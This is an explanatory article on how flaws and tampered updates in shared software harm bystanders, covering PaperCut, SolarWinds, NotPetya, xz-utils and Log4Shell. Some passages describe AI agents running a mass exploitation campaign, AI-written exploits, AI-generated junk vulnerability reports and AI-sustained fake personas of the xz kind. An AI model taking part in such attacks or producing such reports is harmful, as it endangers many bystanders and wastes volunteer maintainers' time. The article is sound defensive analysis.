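# Collateral damage from AI-driven attacks on shared software

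## How one software flaw reaches people nobody targeted

Collateral damage from a cyberattack is harm to people or organisations the attacker didn't target. These bystanders can be harmed by the attack itself or by the response to it. A shop's website might go offline while its hosting company fights off an intruder, or a school might lose its pupils' records to a criminal who had never heard of the school.

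Software flaws often harm people nobody targeted because programmers almost never write a whole program themselves. They use libraries, which are ready-made code for tasks such as sending mail or resizing pictures, and run their programs on operating systems and web servers that millions of other people also use. A mistake in one shared piece is present in every product and website that uses it. A mistake that lets someone break a security rule, such as by reading a private file, is called a vulnerability. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually receive a CVE number, which identifies them in a shared catalogue. AI models can now find vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them, carry out attacks and report vulnerabilities to the people who must fix them. Each of these abilities affects the spread of harm differently.

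### What one ordinary website contains

A primary school might have a website with term dates and a contact form. It rents space from a hosting company and uses WordPress, a free publishing program. The layers of software that run the site, called its hosting stack, are an operating system, a web server that answers requests, the PHP language runtime that executes WordPress's code, and WordPress itself. The school may have chosen WordPress, but the hosting company chose the rest and probably runs the same set for thousands of other customers.

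In August 2026, 70.5% of the websites whose server-side language W3Techs could identify shared one language, PHP (*Usage statistics of PHP for websites*, 2026). Of those PHP sites, 29.4% ran version 7 and 8.0% ran version 5. The PHP project no longer fixes flaws in either version.

WordPress also comes with dependencies, other software that it needs to run. WordPress publishes a list of the outside libraries in each release, among them jQuery and React, which many other websites use to make pages interactive. The original makers of three libraries on the list effectively abandoned them, and the WordPress project "adopted" the code. Even when a library is still maintained, a new version doesn't reach the school until WordPress ships it and somebody installs that release. For example, WordPress' *External Libraries component*, the project's list of open tasks in this area, has tickets to update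 PHPMailer, which sends mail, and getID3, which reads media files, both planned for WordPress 7.2.

A project's dependencies often have dependencies of their own, which are called transitive dependencies. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) describes a Java project that declares 8 packages and ends up with 127. Across 500 popular projects in ten programming ecosystems, the average ratio of transitive to declared packages was 24.7 for Java's Maven, 4.3 for JavaScript's npm and 1.2 for PHP's Packagist. A few extreme projects raise the Java average (one had a ratio of 198.5), but 28% of the Java projects had a ratio above ten.

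A flaw in one package can spread to all the software that depends on it. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) found that about 1% of Java releases had a known vulnerability in their own code, while 46.8% inherited one from a dependency. A program that inherits a flawed package may not be open to attack, because it may never call the faulty part. Someone still has to check, which requires knowing that the package is there.

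People often don't know what their software depends on. In an old WordPress discussion, *Should we reconsider the External Libraries mentions on the credits.php page?*, even a contributor, youknowriad, could only guess that the number of direct dependencies was "probably more than a hundred". In *What Is Under the Hood?*, Tamanna and Uddin (2026) ran a standard scanner over 904 public code repositories for the construction industry and could complete the assessment for only 494 (54.6%). Of those, four in five contained at least one dependency version with a published vulnerability, and two families of packages reached about 70% of the affected repositories.

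Paying for software does not avoid the problem. According to Synopsys, 97% of the applications audited for a 2025 industry report contained open-source code, and 64% of those open-source components were transitive, meaning that other components had brought them in. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) reported that the average number of vulnerabilities per audited codebase had risen from 280 to 581 a year later, though a small group of applications with very high counts raised the average.

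### From a flaw to an installed fix

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, helps to organise such repairs. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in the library that sends the school's contact-form mail. The researcher reports it privately to the library's maintainers, the people who review changes, fix flaws and publish releases, often without pay. If the flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC may join in. The maintainers then triage the report, deciding whether it is real, whether it is a security matter and how urgent it is. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* notes that in a project with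 one to five maintainers, the maintainers may be the entire security team.

Next the maintainers write a fix, normally in private, because an attacker who sees them testing it in public could exploit the flaw before anyone can install the fix. The OpenSSF (Open Source Security Foundation) warns that because few people look at a private fix, it may not cure the flaw, or it may break something else. The maintainers also request a CVE number. If hosting companies or cloud providers depend on the library, the maintainers may warn them early under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaw secret until release day. Telling maintainers privately and holding back publication until a fix is ready is called coordinated disclosure. It works as long as everybody keeps the secret, and each extra recipient and extra day of waiting makes a leak more likely.

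A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix available. Once a fix is public, the vulnerability is called an n-day. Users who install the fix are safer, but those who don't may be worse off than before, because an attacker can compare the repaired version with the old one and work out what was wrong. The attacker still needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that makes use of the vulnerability. Sometimes a researcher has already published a demonstration version, called a proof of concept, though it may not work in practice.

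Deployment is the last phase, and in CERT/CC's table of roles only the deployer, whoever runs the affected system, acts in it. The school has more than one deployer. Its hosting company installs fixes for the operating system and PHP. For the mail library, WordPress has to adopt the new version first, and then an automatic updater or a member of staff has to install the new WordPress. Even if everyone earlier in the chain does their job perfectly, the school stays open to attack until the fixes are installed.

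### Four routes to a bystander

The simplest route is indiscriminate exploitation, in which someone attacks every reachable system that has a flaw, no matter whose it is. In late August 2026 the makers of PaperCut, a program that manages printing in schools and offices, published a security advisory. Four days later an attacker broke into the first victim. GreyNoise, a company that watches attack traffic through a network of sensors, counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The flaws allowed remote code execution, which is the ability to run commands of one's choice on someone else's machine over a network. Of the 440 systems, 204 belonged to the education sector, and GreyNoise thinks the most likely reason is that schools buy PaperCut. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise counted nine victims in South Africa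 and five in Brazil, which were both on the list.

People can also lose a service that no attacker touched. When a fix is late or an intrusion is under way, the safest course may be to switch systems off. The construction group Bouygues did so as a precaution after a ransomware attack in January 2020, according to Tamanna and Uddin. A hosting company faces the same choice for all its customers when a flaw becomes public too early. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes such a case in October 2026, when two critical PHP flaws leaked before their fix was released. The alternative is to add a protection quickly, often a new rule in a web application firewall, a filter in front of a website that blocks requests matching known attacks. Such filters do work, and one stopped at least one attempt in the PaperCut campaign. But a provider may run the same filter for a vast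 number of sites, and a bad rule can then take down sites that were in no danger.

Customers can also buy a vulnerable component without knowing it, because it comes inside another product. Tamanna and Uddin cite an advisory from Autodesk, which makes design programs for architects and engineers, on 20 vulnerabilities in one component bundled with AutoCAD, Revit, Civil 3D and other products. An engineering firm with several of these programs had several copies of the vulnerable component, and the product names gave no hint of it. Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library used inside thousands of other products, is the famous case. Customers usually cannot repair such a component themselves and must wait for each seller to fix its own product. They may also think they have already fixed the problem when they haven't. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Attack of the Clones*, noted in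 2015 that some printer drivers install their own, possibly older, copy of Adobe Reader, so a person who updates the main copy may still have a vulnerable one.

The last route doesn't require an attack. Maintainers have to spend time reading vulnerability reports to find out which ones matter, and many reports are now AI slop, meaning plausible AI-written text with little or no substance. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), blames backlogs for the closure of reporting programmes at curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, and at HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people for finding flaws in open-source software. CIS calls this a problem of quantity, which seems right, since a hundred correct reports in a week would also swamp three volunteers. Nobody targeted the maintainers, or the users who remain exposed to a serious flaw because the report describing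 it hasn't been read.

### Four jobs for AI

The term "AI-driven attack" can cover finding flaws, writing exploits, running attacks and producing reports. Evidence that AI does one of these well is weak evidence that it does the others well.

deSouza (2026) writes in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that general-purpose AI models can excel at finding software flaws without being designed for it. This does no harm when a maintainer fixes the flaw before anyone exploits it. deSouza, a Google executive who sells security products, expects developers to eventually build the same ability into their own work, which would make code harder to attack than ever, but he worries about the period before that happens.

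After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write a working exploit. In May 2026 Google announced the first case it had identified of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a wide scale, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. The use of AI and the reason the wide-scale attack did not take place are both Google's judgements, and the second is a guess.

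The PaperCut campaign is much firmer evidence of AI's role in running attacks, because GreyNoise could watch the attacker's own machines. The attacker directed hundreds of AI agents, using OpenAI's Codex as the agent software and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first break-in came just under four hours after the attacker set up an empty workspace. When the full campaign started the next morning, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. AI also helped write the exploits, so this case involves two of the four jobs. AI did not find the flaws, since PaperCut had already published its advisory.

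Producing vulnerability reports is easily confused with finding flaws. A model can write a confident, well-formatted report about a vulnerability that does not exist, and a maintainer will have to spend an afternoon confirming that the report is wrong. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation, which a count of reports received would not have been enough to show.

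### How many systems are still open when the exploit arrives

How much harm an n-day can do depends heavily on timing, and a simple formula borrowed from radioactive decay gives a feel for it. Let h be the patching half-life, the number of days in which owners patch half of the vulnerable systems. The share still unpatched t days after the fix comes out is then

2^(−t/h)

This assumes that owners patch the same fraction of the remaining systems every day, about 2.3% when h = 30. An attacker whose exploit is ready on day 20 finds 2^(−20/30), or about 63%, of systems unpatched, while one who is ready on day 0 finds all of them unpatched. The table also includes some other half-lives and day 4, the gap between PaperCut's advisory and the first break-in.

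| Days since the fix | h = 21 | h = 30 | h = 51 | h = 87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 88% | 91% | 95% | 97% |
| 20 | 52% | 63% | 76% | 85% |
| 90 | 5% | 13% | 29% | 49% |

The early rows show that on day 4, industries that patch quickly by ordinary standards are almost as exposed as slow ones, because nearly everyone is still unpatched. If AI cuts the time needed to write an exploit from weeks to days, fairly prompt patchers lose most of their advantage.

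All these half-lives were measured, but the measurements disagree. Qualys (2003), a security company, derived the 30-day figure for critical flaws from 1.5 million scans. Its *Laws 2.0 Declared* (2009) found 30 days again, with 21 for service firms and 51 for manufacturers. Nappa and colleagues followed desktop programs on 8.4 million computers and got a median of 45 days, while *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses about 100. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that the rating firm found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Yet Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, used Qualys records and found only 35% of such flaws still open 28 days after the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed them. Organisations that pay for a scanner probably patch sooner than others, which may explain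 part of the gap.

The half-life of unpatched systems lengthens over time because the most diligent owners patch first. In another Qualys analysis, 85% of vulnerable systems were unpatched at disclosure, 33% at 21 days and 12% after 90 days. These figures imply a half-life of about 15 days over the first three weeks and about 47 days over the next ten.

Some systems never get a fix. Abbasi puts the share that stays unfixed at 9%, or roughly 47 million instances, counting each flaw on each machine separately. If 9% of systems stay open forever and the rest follow the 30-day curve, 66% are open on day 20, compared with 63% if every system follows the curve. On day 180, about 10% are still open, compared with under 2%. Systems that are never fixed therefore matter much more to an attacker who waits months than to one who strikes within weeks.

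Programs that share code can also receive fixes for the same flaw on different days. Nappa and colleagues studied 80 vulnerabilities in code shared by two programs and found that the two fixes came out up to 118 days apart, with a median gap of 11 days. Attackers can learn about the flaw from the first fix while users of the other program still have nothing to install. With a zero-day, no users of either program have a fix yet.

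An attacker may be unable to break into an open system because the exploit fails on its configuration, a firewall blocks it, or the machine is not reachable from the internet. The formula therefore gives something closer to an upper limit on break-ins. Break-ins also vary in severity. In the PaperCut campaign, GreyNoise saw the attacker take full administrative control of the network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker had not yet followed up on the others. The formula also counts systems rather than people, so a server with the records of several hundred children counts the same as an empty test site.

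## SolarWinds, NotPetya and xz-utils: harmful code sent through trusted updates

The half-life calculation assumes that a system becomes safe on the day it receives its update. That assumption fails when an attacker has tampered with the update. Customers then install the harmful code themselves, and the most diligent install it first. Security specialists call this a supply chain attack, because the attacker reaches customers through their supplier.

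In 2017 attackers used updates to a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, which destroyed data on computers around the world. In 2020 Russian spies hid a backdoor in updates from SolarWinds, an American software company. In 2024 a still-unidentified attacker hid a backdoor in xz-utils, a free compression tool found on almost every Linux system. None of these attacks is known to have depended on AI.

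The three attackers showed very different degrees of restraint. It helps to compare the reach of each attack (who receives the harmful code) separately from its selection (which of those recipients the attacker then goes after). SolarWinds is the best example of an attack with enormous reach and very narrow selection.

### SolarWinds: 18,000 recipients and about a hundred victims

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that IT departments use to monitor their networks. Attackers first gained access to Orion in about September 2019, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on the SolarWinds Cyber Espionage Attack* (2021). They got into the build process, which turns source code into installable software. After a successful test, they used it in February 2020 to add a backdoor, a hidden way in, later named Sunburst. SolarWinds unknowingly sent Sunburst to customers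 in updates between March and June. The attackers then removed it from new updates but left the copies that customers had already installed. FireEye, a security company, alerted SolarWinds on 12 December, about nine months after the first bad update.

The SolarWinds attack had fewer victims than the 18,000 that press reports often gave. In its *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the US financial markets regulator, SolarWinds said it had over 300,000 customers. It had written to about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed a tampered version. Five months later, the company explained in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the 18,000 came from download records. Some of those customers never installed the download, and others put it on a server with no internet access, where Sunburst could not contact the attackers. From a sample of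 internet address lookups, SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through Sunburst.

The US government's count was slightly higher. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), Anne Neuberger reported that nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had been compromised. EuRepoC (2024), a European database of cyber incidents, adds six EU institutions. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, but both counts could be right, because the US cybersecurity agency CISA had evidence that the same attackers also got into networks by routes unrelated to Orion. By either count, the attackers went after less than 1% of the customers who had downloaded the backdoor.

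Neuberger called the campaign "broad and indiscriminate", while SolarWinds presumed that it was "highly targeted". They were describing different stages of the attack. The tampered update went to anybody who used Orion, but the attackers followed it up only where they saw something worth stealing.

### What the other recipients had to do

CISA acknowledged in *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* that the attackers had not followed up on every Sunburst infection. But a company that found Sunburst on a server had no way of knowing at first whether anyone had used it.

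On Sunday 13 December, CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect or switch off the affected versions of Orion immediately and to report back by noon on Monday. In January, CISA sorted federal networks into three categories. Category 1 networks had never run a tampered version. Category 2 networks had run one, but a forensic investigation had shown that Sunburst had at most sent its initial signals to the attackers. Category 3 networks showed evidence of further activity by the attackers.

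An agency with a Category 2 network, which the attackers had ignored, still had to rebuild its Orion servers completely and reset every account those servers had used. Even an agency in Category 1 had to upgrade and add protections if it wanted to keep Orion. CISA reasoned that the attackers had spent a long time inside SolarWinds and might know of other weaknesses in the code. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021), an official explained that the nine agencies the attackers entered had more to do, including an independent review to confirm that the intruders had gone.

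The best evidence on private companies comes from the New York State Department of Financial Services, which interviewed 88 banks, insurers and other financial firms with vulnerable versions of Orion. None had reported that the attackers used their access, but all 88 searched their systems and logs for signs of an intrusion. Sixty-six disconnected Orion, 64 installed fixes and 14 replaced it with another product. Many did more than one of these. Five of the firms with Sunburst rebuilt their servers.

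Only 36 of the 88 had Sunburst. The other 52 had older or newer versions with a separate vulnerability, called Supernova, and 47 of them had dealt with it before SolarWinds announced it. The news about Sunburst and the uncertainty about Orion in general had prompted many of them to act. So the attack also created work for customers who had never received the backdoor.

Sixteen of those 52 firms had not updated Orion since 2019 or earlier, and the department noted that this neglect may have saved them from Sunburst. The other 36 firms had Sunburst. They could have removed it by installing updates that SolarWinds released in August and October, so customers who updated in the spring and then stopped were the most exposed. An intruder might still have got in before the later updates were released.

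These are counts of actions, and nobody has published a reliable total in dollars. Neuberger gave no figure when a reporter asked her for one. Bitsight's *The Financial Impact of SolarWinds* gives an estimate of $90 million, from a model that two companies published a month after the discovery. The estimate covers only investigation and response costs for firms that had cyber insurance. Bloomberg Law's *Insurers' Bill for SolarWinds Hack Estimated at Just $90 Million* (2021) pointed out that federal agencies typically don't buy such insurance, so the estimate leaves out much of the cost.

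CIO Influence's *New Research Finds the SolarWinds Cyber Attack Cost Affected Companies* gives a much higher figure. It cites a survey, commissioned by the security vendor IronNet, that put the average cost at 11% of annual revenue. That is hard to believe, because the average affected company would then have lost about as large a share of its revenue as SolarWinds itself. SecurityWeek reported that the attack had cost SolarWinds tens of millions of dollars, plus a $26 million settlement with shareholders, in a year when it expected revenue of about $700 million.

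The customers that the attackers ignored probably paid more in total than the victims, because small checking costs add up across thousands of organisations. Suppose 18,000 customers received the code and the attackers entered 100 of them. If the other 17,900 all checked their systems, they would together spend more than the victims lost unless the average intrusion cost over 179 times as much as the average check. If a check cost $20,000, for example, the average intrusion would have to cost about $3.6 million for the totals to be equal. If only half of the ignored customers checked, the ratio would fall to about 90. Both costs are unknown, and an intrusion could cost a great deal more for a government department that lost secrets.

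### NotPetya: an attack that nobody steered

Companies in Ukraine use an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax and invoice data to the government. The American drug company Merck had it on a server in its Ukrainian office. *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a New Jersey Appellate Division ruling in Merck's dispute with its insurers, gives Merck's account of the attack. Some time before 14 April 2017, attackers got into the system that M.E.Doc's makers used to distribute updates. They sent customers updates containing a backdoor that let them collect information from each infected company and send instructions back.

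The attackers could therefore have chosen their victims one by one, as the SolarWinds attackers later did. Instead, on 27 June they released NotPetya, which encrypted a machine's data, made the machine unusable and then displayed a ransom demand. Victims paid thousands of dollars within hours, but paying did not bring their files back, because NotPetya was a wiper, a program meant to destroy data.

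NotPetya also copied itself across networks automatically. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000. Most of those machines presumably had nothing to do with Ukrainian tax returns, but they were on the same global network as one server that did. Self-spreading code can thus extend an attack far beyond the people who installed the update, a problem that returned in 2025 with malware in software packages.

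NotPetya spread to at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft, the steel and mining company Evraz and Home Credit bank. When Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018, Russia denied responsibility and pointed to those infections, as Fortune (2018) reported. This was a weak defence, because a program that spreads by itself can easily reach the country that released it. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over NotPetya and other attacks. The attackers' choice of a Ukrainian program suggests that they wanted to hurt Ukraine, but they did little else to select their victims.

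The Danish shipping company Maersk became the best-known bystander. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said at Davos in January 2018 that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. In its August 2017 interim report, Maersk forecast a loss of $200–300 million and attributed it to business missed while its systems were down. Fortune instead gave up to $300 million as the cost of replacing the machines. At Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, staff lost the use of computers for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week, according to the US Justice Department.

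### Where the $10 billion comes from

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. It goes back to a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). The White House did not publish a calculation that others could check. Greenberg also listed losses for six large companies:

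| Company | Loss in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Merck | 870 |
| FedEx (through its subsidiary TNT Express) | 400 |
| Saint-Gobain | 384 |
| Maersk | 300 |
| Mondelez | 188 |
| Reckitt Benckiser | 129 |

These add up to about $2.3 billion, so over three-quarters of the $10 billion is not attributed to any named victim. Even the named losses are uncertain. According to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion from its insurers, over half a billion more than Greenberg's figure for the company.

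US prosecutors attributed nearly $1 billion in losses to just three victims: Heritage Valley, TNT Express and a large drug manufacturer. Bloomberg Law cited an industry estimate of more than $3 billion in insured losses. Many victims had little or no insurance for this kind of event, so a total of several billion dollars seems safe and $10 billion is quite possible. The $10 billion figure is still an official's estimate, not a measurement.

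### Whether insurers had to pay a bystander

Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, which together covered up to $1.75 billion after a $150 million deductible. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Kroll, a consultant the insurers had hired, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack.

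Merck sued its insurers, and the trial judge ruled in its favor in December 2021. By the time the New Jersey Appellate Division heard the case, many of the insurers had settled, leaving eight that disputed $699,475,000, just under 40% of Merck's cover. An insurance trade association supported the eight, arguing that any unfriendly action by a state counts as hostile. A group of international lawyers replied that "war" and "hostilities" have long meant the use of armed force between rival states.

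The appeal judges sided with Merck in May 2023. In their view, the insurers' reading would have "stretched the meaning of 'hostile' to its outer limit" (Sims, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*). The attack had gone through a civilian accounting firm to its civilian customers, and the judges considered it wholly outside any armed conflict. The trial judge had reasoned, more practically, that insurers had known for years that states carry out cyberattacks but had never changed the exclusion's wording, so Merck could reasonably assume it meant ordinary war.

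The trial judge's reason seems the better one. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, so it is much easier to argue that Merck had no part in the conflict than that a 2017 attack on Ukrainian businesses was wholly unconnected with it. Neither court had to decide whether Russia was responsible for the attack.

Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. Mondelez had already settled a similar dispute with Zurich in 2022. Because both cases settled, the rulings leave much unresolved, and insurers have since rewritten their policies. In 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude some large state-backed attacks from their cyber policies, starting in March 2023. Bystanders in a future attack like NotPetya may therefore have less cover than Merck did. Merck's policies already contained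 a clause that covered some computer failures only after "a malicious act directed at the NAMED INSURED", which a company that wasn't the target would have trouble proving.

### xz-utils: two years of being helpful

The attacks on SolarWinds and M.E.Doc began with a break-in. Whoever attacked xz-utils got in by volunteering.

One unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained xz-utils for most of its history. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes to the public mailing list. The following spring, the list received complaints under two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, that everything took too long. Kumar wrote in June 2022 that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that the current one had "lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore".

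Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues. He reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project" and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens answered that he was sorry about Collin's health, but that "the community desires more", and suggested handing over part of the work. Before the end of the month, Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

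Kumar and Ens left almost no trace elsewhere online, and they stopped posting once Tan had the job. Many people who have studied the messages think one person or group ran all three accounts, which is likely but unproven. Maintainers get impatient messages from real users too, so Collin had no particular reason to be suspicious. Such complaints were a burden on volunteers well before AI-written reports added to it.

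By March 2023 Tan was publishing releases. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor. Tan then pressed several Linux distributions, which combine Linux and its accompanying programs into a complete system, to adopt the new version quickly.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to most Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't need xz, but some distributions had modified it to work with another part of the system that did, which made xz an indirect dependency. On an affected server, anyone with a particular secret key could have run code remotely. Debian and Fedora, two of the distributions involved, are the basis for Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which run a large share of the world's commercial servers. If the backdoor had gone unnoticed through another year or two of updates, its reach would probably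 have been far greater than that of SolarWinds, though any exact number would be a guess.

The key also made the xz-utils backdoor the most selective design of the three. Every affected server would have had the same backdoor, but only the person or group with the key could have used it, even if other criminals had found it.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. He was measuring database performance on a test version of Debian and noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should have. He remembered some odd error messages from earlier tests and traced both problems to xz. He told Debian and a private list of distributors' security teams, and published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first backdoored release.

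Freund wrote that few distributions had adopted the two versions yet, and that those which had were mostly using them in pre-release systems. The backdoor reached the testing and unstable branches of Debian, development versions of Fedora and a few distributions that ship new software very quickly, such as openSUSE Tumbleweed. It did not reach the stable release of Debian or any regular release of Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which adopt new versions after months of testing. Few production servers were therefore at risk, though people still had to do a lot of checking. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, delayed a test release by a week to rebuild its packages.

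Delay also protected the New York firms that avoided Sunburst because they hadn't updated in over a year. This conflicts with the standard advice to install every update immediately. Waiting a month to update gives other people time to discover a backdoor, but it also gives attackers a month to exploit flaws that the update would have fixed. Distributions such as Debian address this by releasing small security fixes immediately and holding back everything else, which helps only if the fixes themselves are free of malicious code.

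There is no sign that Jia Tan used AI, but current AI models could produce much of what the campaign needed with little effort: several believable personas with plausible complaints, and a long supply of competent, routine code changes. The attack on xz was demanding because it took two years of patient work, and one attacker with AI could now sustain that work on many projects at the same time.

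### Do selective attackers owe anything to everyone else?

In April 2021 the US government formally blamed the SolarWinds hack on the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), a reporter asked why Russia should be punished for what was, by most accounts, espionage, since the United States and its allies spy too.

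An official gave three reasons for the U.S. response to the SolarWinds hack. The attackers could spy on or disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. They could have moved from spying to disruption faster than any defender could react. They had also placed "an undue burden on the mostly private-sector victims", who had to pay for the clean-up. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Government Responds to SolarWinds Hack* interprets the response as an attempt to set new norms for espionage.

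The Russian side of the argument has some merit. States have always spied, and nobody expects a spy service to pay for repairs to its targets' security. The SolarWinds attackers entered very few of the networks open to them, and no one has reported that they destroyed any. According to Insurance Business' *SolarWinds Trojan hack could cost cyber insurers CA$115 million*, analysts thought the incident would have been a "cyber catastrophe", which they defined as one costing over $200 million, if the attackers had concentrated on destroying networks. NotPetya was an attack of that kind. Besides, companies have to search their systems whenever somebody discovers a serious flaw in common software, and usually there is no one to blame.

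But the organisations that the attackers spared had no way of knowing it. A bank with Sunburst on its network had to act as though someone had used it, so its costs were the same even if the Russian attackers had decided to leave it alone. The attackers could easily have foreseen this. They wanted to get into about a hundred organisations and chose a method that put a backdoor into thousands. A programmer's accidental flaw also takes up everyone's time, but the attackers planted theirs on purpose to save effort.

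It seems right, then, to hold attackers responsible for intrusions at the organizations they selected, and for the checking that had to be done at every organization they reached. The SolarWinds attackers deserve credit for showing more restraint than the NotPetya attackers, but calling the operation targeted doesn't excuse them for choosing a convenient method that left 17,900 other organizations to check their systems. If the xz backdoor had spread, whoever held its key would likewise have been responsible for the checking at every organization it reached, even if they had used the key only once.

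In April 2021, the US announced measures that included sanctions on six Russian technology companies, restrictions on Russian government debt and the expulsion of ten Russians from the embassy in Washington. These measures may deter some attackers, but they don't compensate victims, such as a New York bank that has to rebuild a server.

Attackers' selection of targets may also offer less protection than it did in 2020. The SVR presumably pursued so few networks partly because each intrusion took skilled people's time and raised the risk of discovery. The PaperCut attacker had AI agents to do that work. An attacker with that much labour and less fear of being noticed would have much less reason to leave the other 17,900 alone.

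## Log4Shell: a flaw inside thousands of other products

The flaw in Log4j was an honest mistake, unlike the backdoors in Orion and xz-utils. Log4j is a free Java library for logging, or recording what a program does, such as who signed in and what went wrong. In 2013 its volunteer maintainers accepted a new feature without noticing that it could make Log4j treat a stranger's text as an instruction and run the stranger's code. The public learned of this vulnerability, Log4Shell, on 9 December 2021. By then programmers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and into products whose owners had never heard of it.

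The attackers who rushed to exploit Log4Shell had scripts and botnets (networks of hijacked machines) but no capable AI agents. The case is therefore a baseline for how fast and how far mass exploitation could go without such agents.

### How the flaw survived for eight years

Prechelt and Fischer (2026), in *More Secure Software Development via Cultural Analysis*, went through the project's old code, discussions and bug reports to find out how the flaw got in. The project already had a security page and a contact address, although they had expected to find a team that didn't think about security. Its most knowledgeable developer, Ralph Goers, had accepted the feature that contained the flaw about a day after an outsider submitted it. Prechelt and Fischer blame a belief within the project that more features are always better. By contrast, the person who wrote the first version of Log4j said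 he used to turn down 95% of requests for changes.

In 2016 the team missed a chance to prevent the disaster. A user complained that the mechanism behind the flaw interfered with his log entries, and suggested switching it off by default. The team added an option to turn it off but left it on by default. By 2018 Goers had forgotten about the feature, and asked his colleagues where Log4j used the part of Java that the feature relied on.

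A lack of money also played a part, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The government had just set up the Board to investigate major cyber incidents. The Board concluded that a reviewer with the right experience could have spotted the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers had no resources for such a review. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security tests would have missed the flaw.

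The Board's explanation fits 2013 well, because few programmers then knew how dangerous that part of Java could be. It fits 2016 less well, because changing a default setting takes almost no work and a user had already asked for the change.

### A leak before the release

On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports Log4j. Apache decided an embargo would be impractical because so many people used the library. The developers discussed their fix in public from 29 November and posted a release candidate on 6 December without a security advisory.

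Three days later the engineer wrote again, because people were discussing the flaw on WeChat. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of an exploit. Apache brought its release forward to 10 December. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, might have worked out the flaw from the release candidate, but couldn't confirm this. If that happened, the public work on the fix revealed the flaw before users had a finished version to install.

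The earliest known use of the flaw began on 1 December and lasted two days. It appeared to be someone testing the Alibaba engineer's proof of concept. The Board searched classified and public information and found no other use before 9 December. After that, one company saw scanning jump in less than two hours.

Researchers then examined Log4j more closely and found more flaws, so Apache published further releases on 14, 18 and 28 December. An organisation that had worked through the weekend to install the first fix had to update Log4j three more times before the New Year.

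### Why it was so hard to find

Apache had no list of Log4j's users, because anyone can download the library without registering. Most of the affected organisations had no list of where they used it either. Suppose a hospital buys an appointment-booking program. The program's maker built it with a reporting tool, which uses a search library, which uses Log4j. The hospital knows only that it has a booking program, and the maker may know only about the reporting tool.

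Google (2021) surveyed Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, to measure how common such chains were. On 16 December it counted 35,863 packages, over 8% of the store, with at least one version that depended on the affected code. The average security advisory there affected 2% of packages, and the median less than 0.1%.

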